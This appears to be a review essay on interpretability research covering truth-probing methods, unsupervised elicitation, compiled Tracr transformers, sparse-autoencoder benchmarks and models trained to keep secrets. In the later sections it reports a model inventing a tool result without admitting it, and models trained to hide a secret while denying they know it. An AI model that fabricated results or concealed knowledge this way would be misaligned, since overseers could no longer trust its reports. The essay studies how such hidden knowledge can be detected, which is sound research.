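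Alice's opinion is like the human simulator's answer on a small scale, because both are what somebody believes, and beliefs can be as consistent as facts. Burns has suggested that a model contains only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues reply that there is reason to expect a model trained on internet text to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

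Even "Alice's opinion" is only one interpretation of what the probes detected. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected whether Alice's word, "positive" or "negative", matched the word at the end of the prompt. That would be a parity code inside the model, and it fits the results equally well.

### Where this work stands in 2026

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method by sorting the activations into groups and adjusting each group separately. If the groups turned out to be the bananas and the sheds, this would remove the difference between them, but if the groups followed the true answers, it could also remove the difference between true and false. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) continued the work on CCS.

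*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. With small training sets, training a model on these labels worked as well as training it on correct ones. The researchers showed the method's limit with pairs of poems. They defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connected a poem's quality with the sun. Searching for consistent labels can bring out a concept that is already prominent in the model, but it doesn't determine which concept people have in mind.

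*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. It compared CCS and other methods that use no labels with training on easy questions and hoping that this carries over to hard ones, a strategy Christiano and colleagues had analysed. The easy questions were about which of two numbers was larger. When the researchers added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. This suggests that the more prominent a feature is in the model, the more it reduces accuracy.

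Another test used the methods to label political statements as true or false. Nearly all of them produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, although the prompt specified accuracy. Many methods' confidence was also as high for political values, where there is no agreed answer, as for mathematics.

Training on easy questions did best in one important case, detecting malicious computer commands when almost all the examples were harmless. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one, where 0.5 is chance. No other method scored above 0.75. Combining methods helped on some tests, but none was reliable across all of them. Newer systems might do better, because the Llama 3.1 models used are much weaker than today's best, and Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the whole model. They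 also warn that failures could go unnoticed, since people would use these methods mainly where they have no correct labels to check against.

Researchers still describe the problem in terms of the two reporters. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it each time how good the evaluator is, and then asking for the answer an ideal evaluator would accept. Nobody can provide examples from an ideal evaluator, so this method also depends on how the model generalises beyond the cases people can check.

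### Networks with a known key

A researcher who builds a network by hand knows what every part of it does. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short, readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One program calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the text "xacx", one part of the network marks the letters as 1, 0, 0, 1, and the next part averages these marks, which gives ½ after the last letter. Anyone who interprets this network can check their interpretation against the program.

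The compiler can also produce the parallel data that other networks lack. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated many pairs of programs and weights and trained a model to translate from weights to programs. It reproduced more than 30 per cent of the test programs exactly, and more than 70 per cent of its translations behaved the same as the originals. Many of its translations therefore differed from the originals in ways that running them would not reveal. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, published 121 programs with their compiled weights.

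Compiled networks are unusually easy to read. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own place in the activations, whereas trained networks seem to store many features in overlapping directions. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained networks to follow known programs. During training, they copied activations from one run into another and rewarded the network when its output changed as the program's would. They also penalised any effect from parts of the network that the program didn't use, which addresses the problem in the 3x + 2 example. The resulting weights looked much more like those of ordinary networks. The collection now has 86 networks, and a comparison on 16 of them clearly separated two circuit-finding methods that had been hard to tell apart in earlier tests.

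Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in tests with planted features. Korznikov and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which all 3,200 features were equally common, which should have made the task easier. One popular design accounted for about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations but recovered only three of the features. Another recovered 99.9 per cent of them, far more than when some features were much rarer than others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a larger and more realistic set of planted features in *SynthSAEBench* and found that a more flexible design reconstructed the activations better by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves.

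Researchers can also use planted features to check the benchmarks themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 trained autoencoders with three deliberately damaged ones and with a perfect dictionary made from the planted features. A sound benchmark should rank the perfect dictionary first and the damaged ones last.

### Models that keep a secret

Large language models are too complicated to compile from a program, but researchers can train one to hold a particular piece of information. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model. Each kind acts on a different secret (a word, a coded instruction or the user's gender) but denies knowing it. The researchers first confirmed that the models used their secrets about as well as an ordinary model given the secret in its prompt. They then asked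 another model to guess each secret from the output of various elicitation methods.

Methods that read activations, including the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, consistently improved the guesses, but the most effective methods used only the model's text. A fair test of a method that reads activations therefore needs to compare its guesses with those made from the text alone.

The guesser also knew what kind of secret to look for, and for gender it had to choose between two answers. An interpreter of an unknown signal doesn't start with such a question, and may never think to ask whether colour and shape match.

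### Do planted meanings resemble natural ones?

A planted meaning may be easier to find than one that arose in training. The secret-word models learned from only 300 conversations about their word, and such narrow training can leave artificial traces in a model's activations. Cywiński and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation. People also plant meanings they already have words for, so a method that finds "gold" in a model trained to hint at gold might still fail to describe a property that no language has a word for.

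When a method is tested on artificial data with planted meanings, failure is more informative than success, as long as the test isn't harder than the real task. We have little reason to trust a method on a language model if it misses most of the features in simple artificial data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthen this argument by showing that their artificial data reproduce several failures already seen with real models, such as good reconstructions from poor features.

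Some tests avoid planting by finding natural behaviour with a known cause. Bazzani and Mossing gave a model clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. They then looked for signs in the NLA's descriptions that the model represented the result as fake. The researchers knew that the model had invented the result, but not whether it represented the result as fake, so a description that didn't mention this might still have been accurate. The scores also varied too much between training runs to compare different versions of the NLA.

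A model's behaviour can provide a firmer check on a translation, because researchers can change a prompt and see what happens. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study led by Karvonen that tested whether methods for reading activations could predict if particular edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several of these methods, including NLAs, did no better than a method that used only the transcript.
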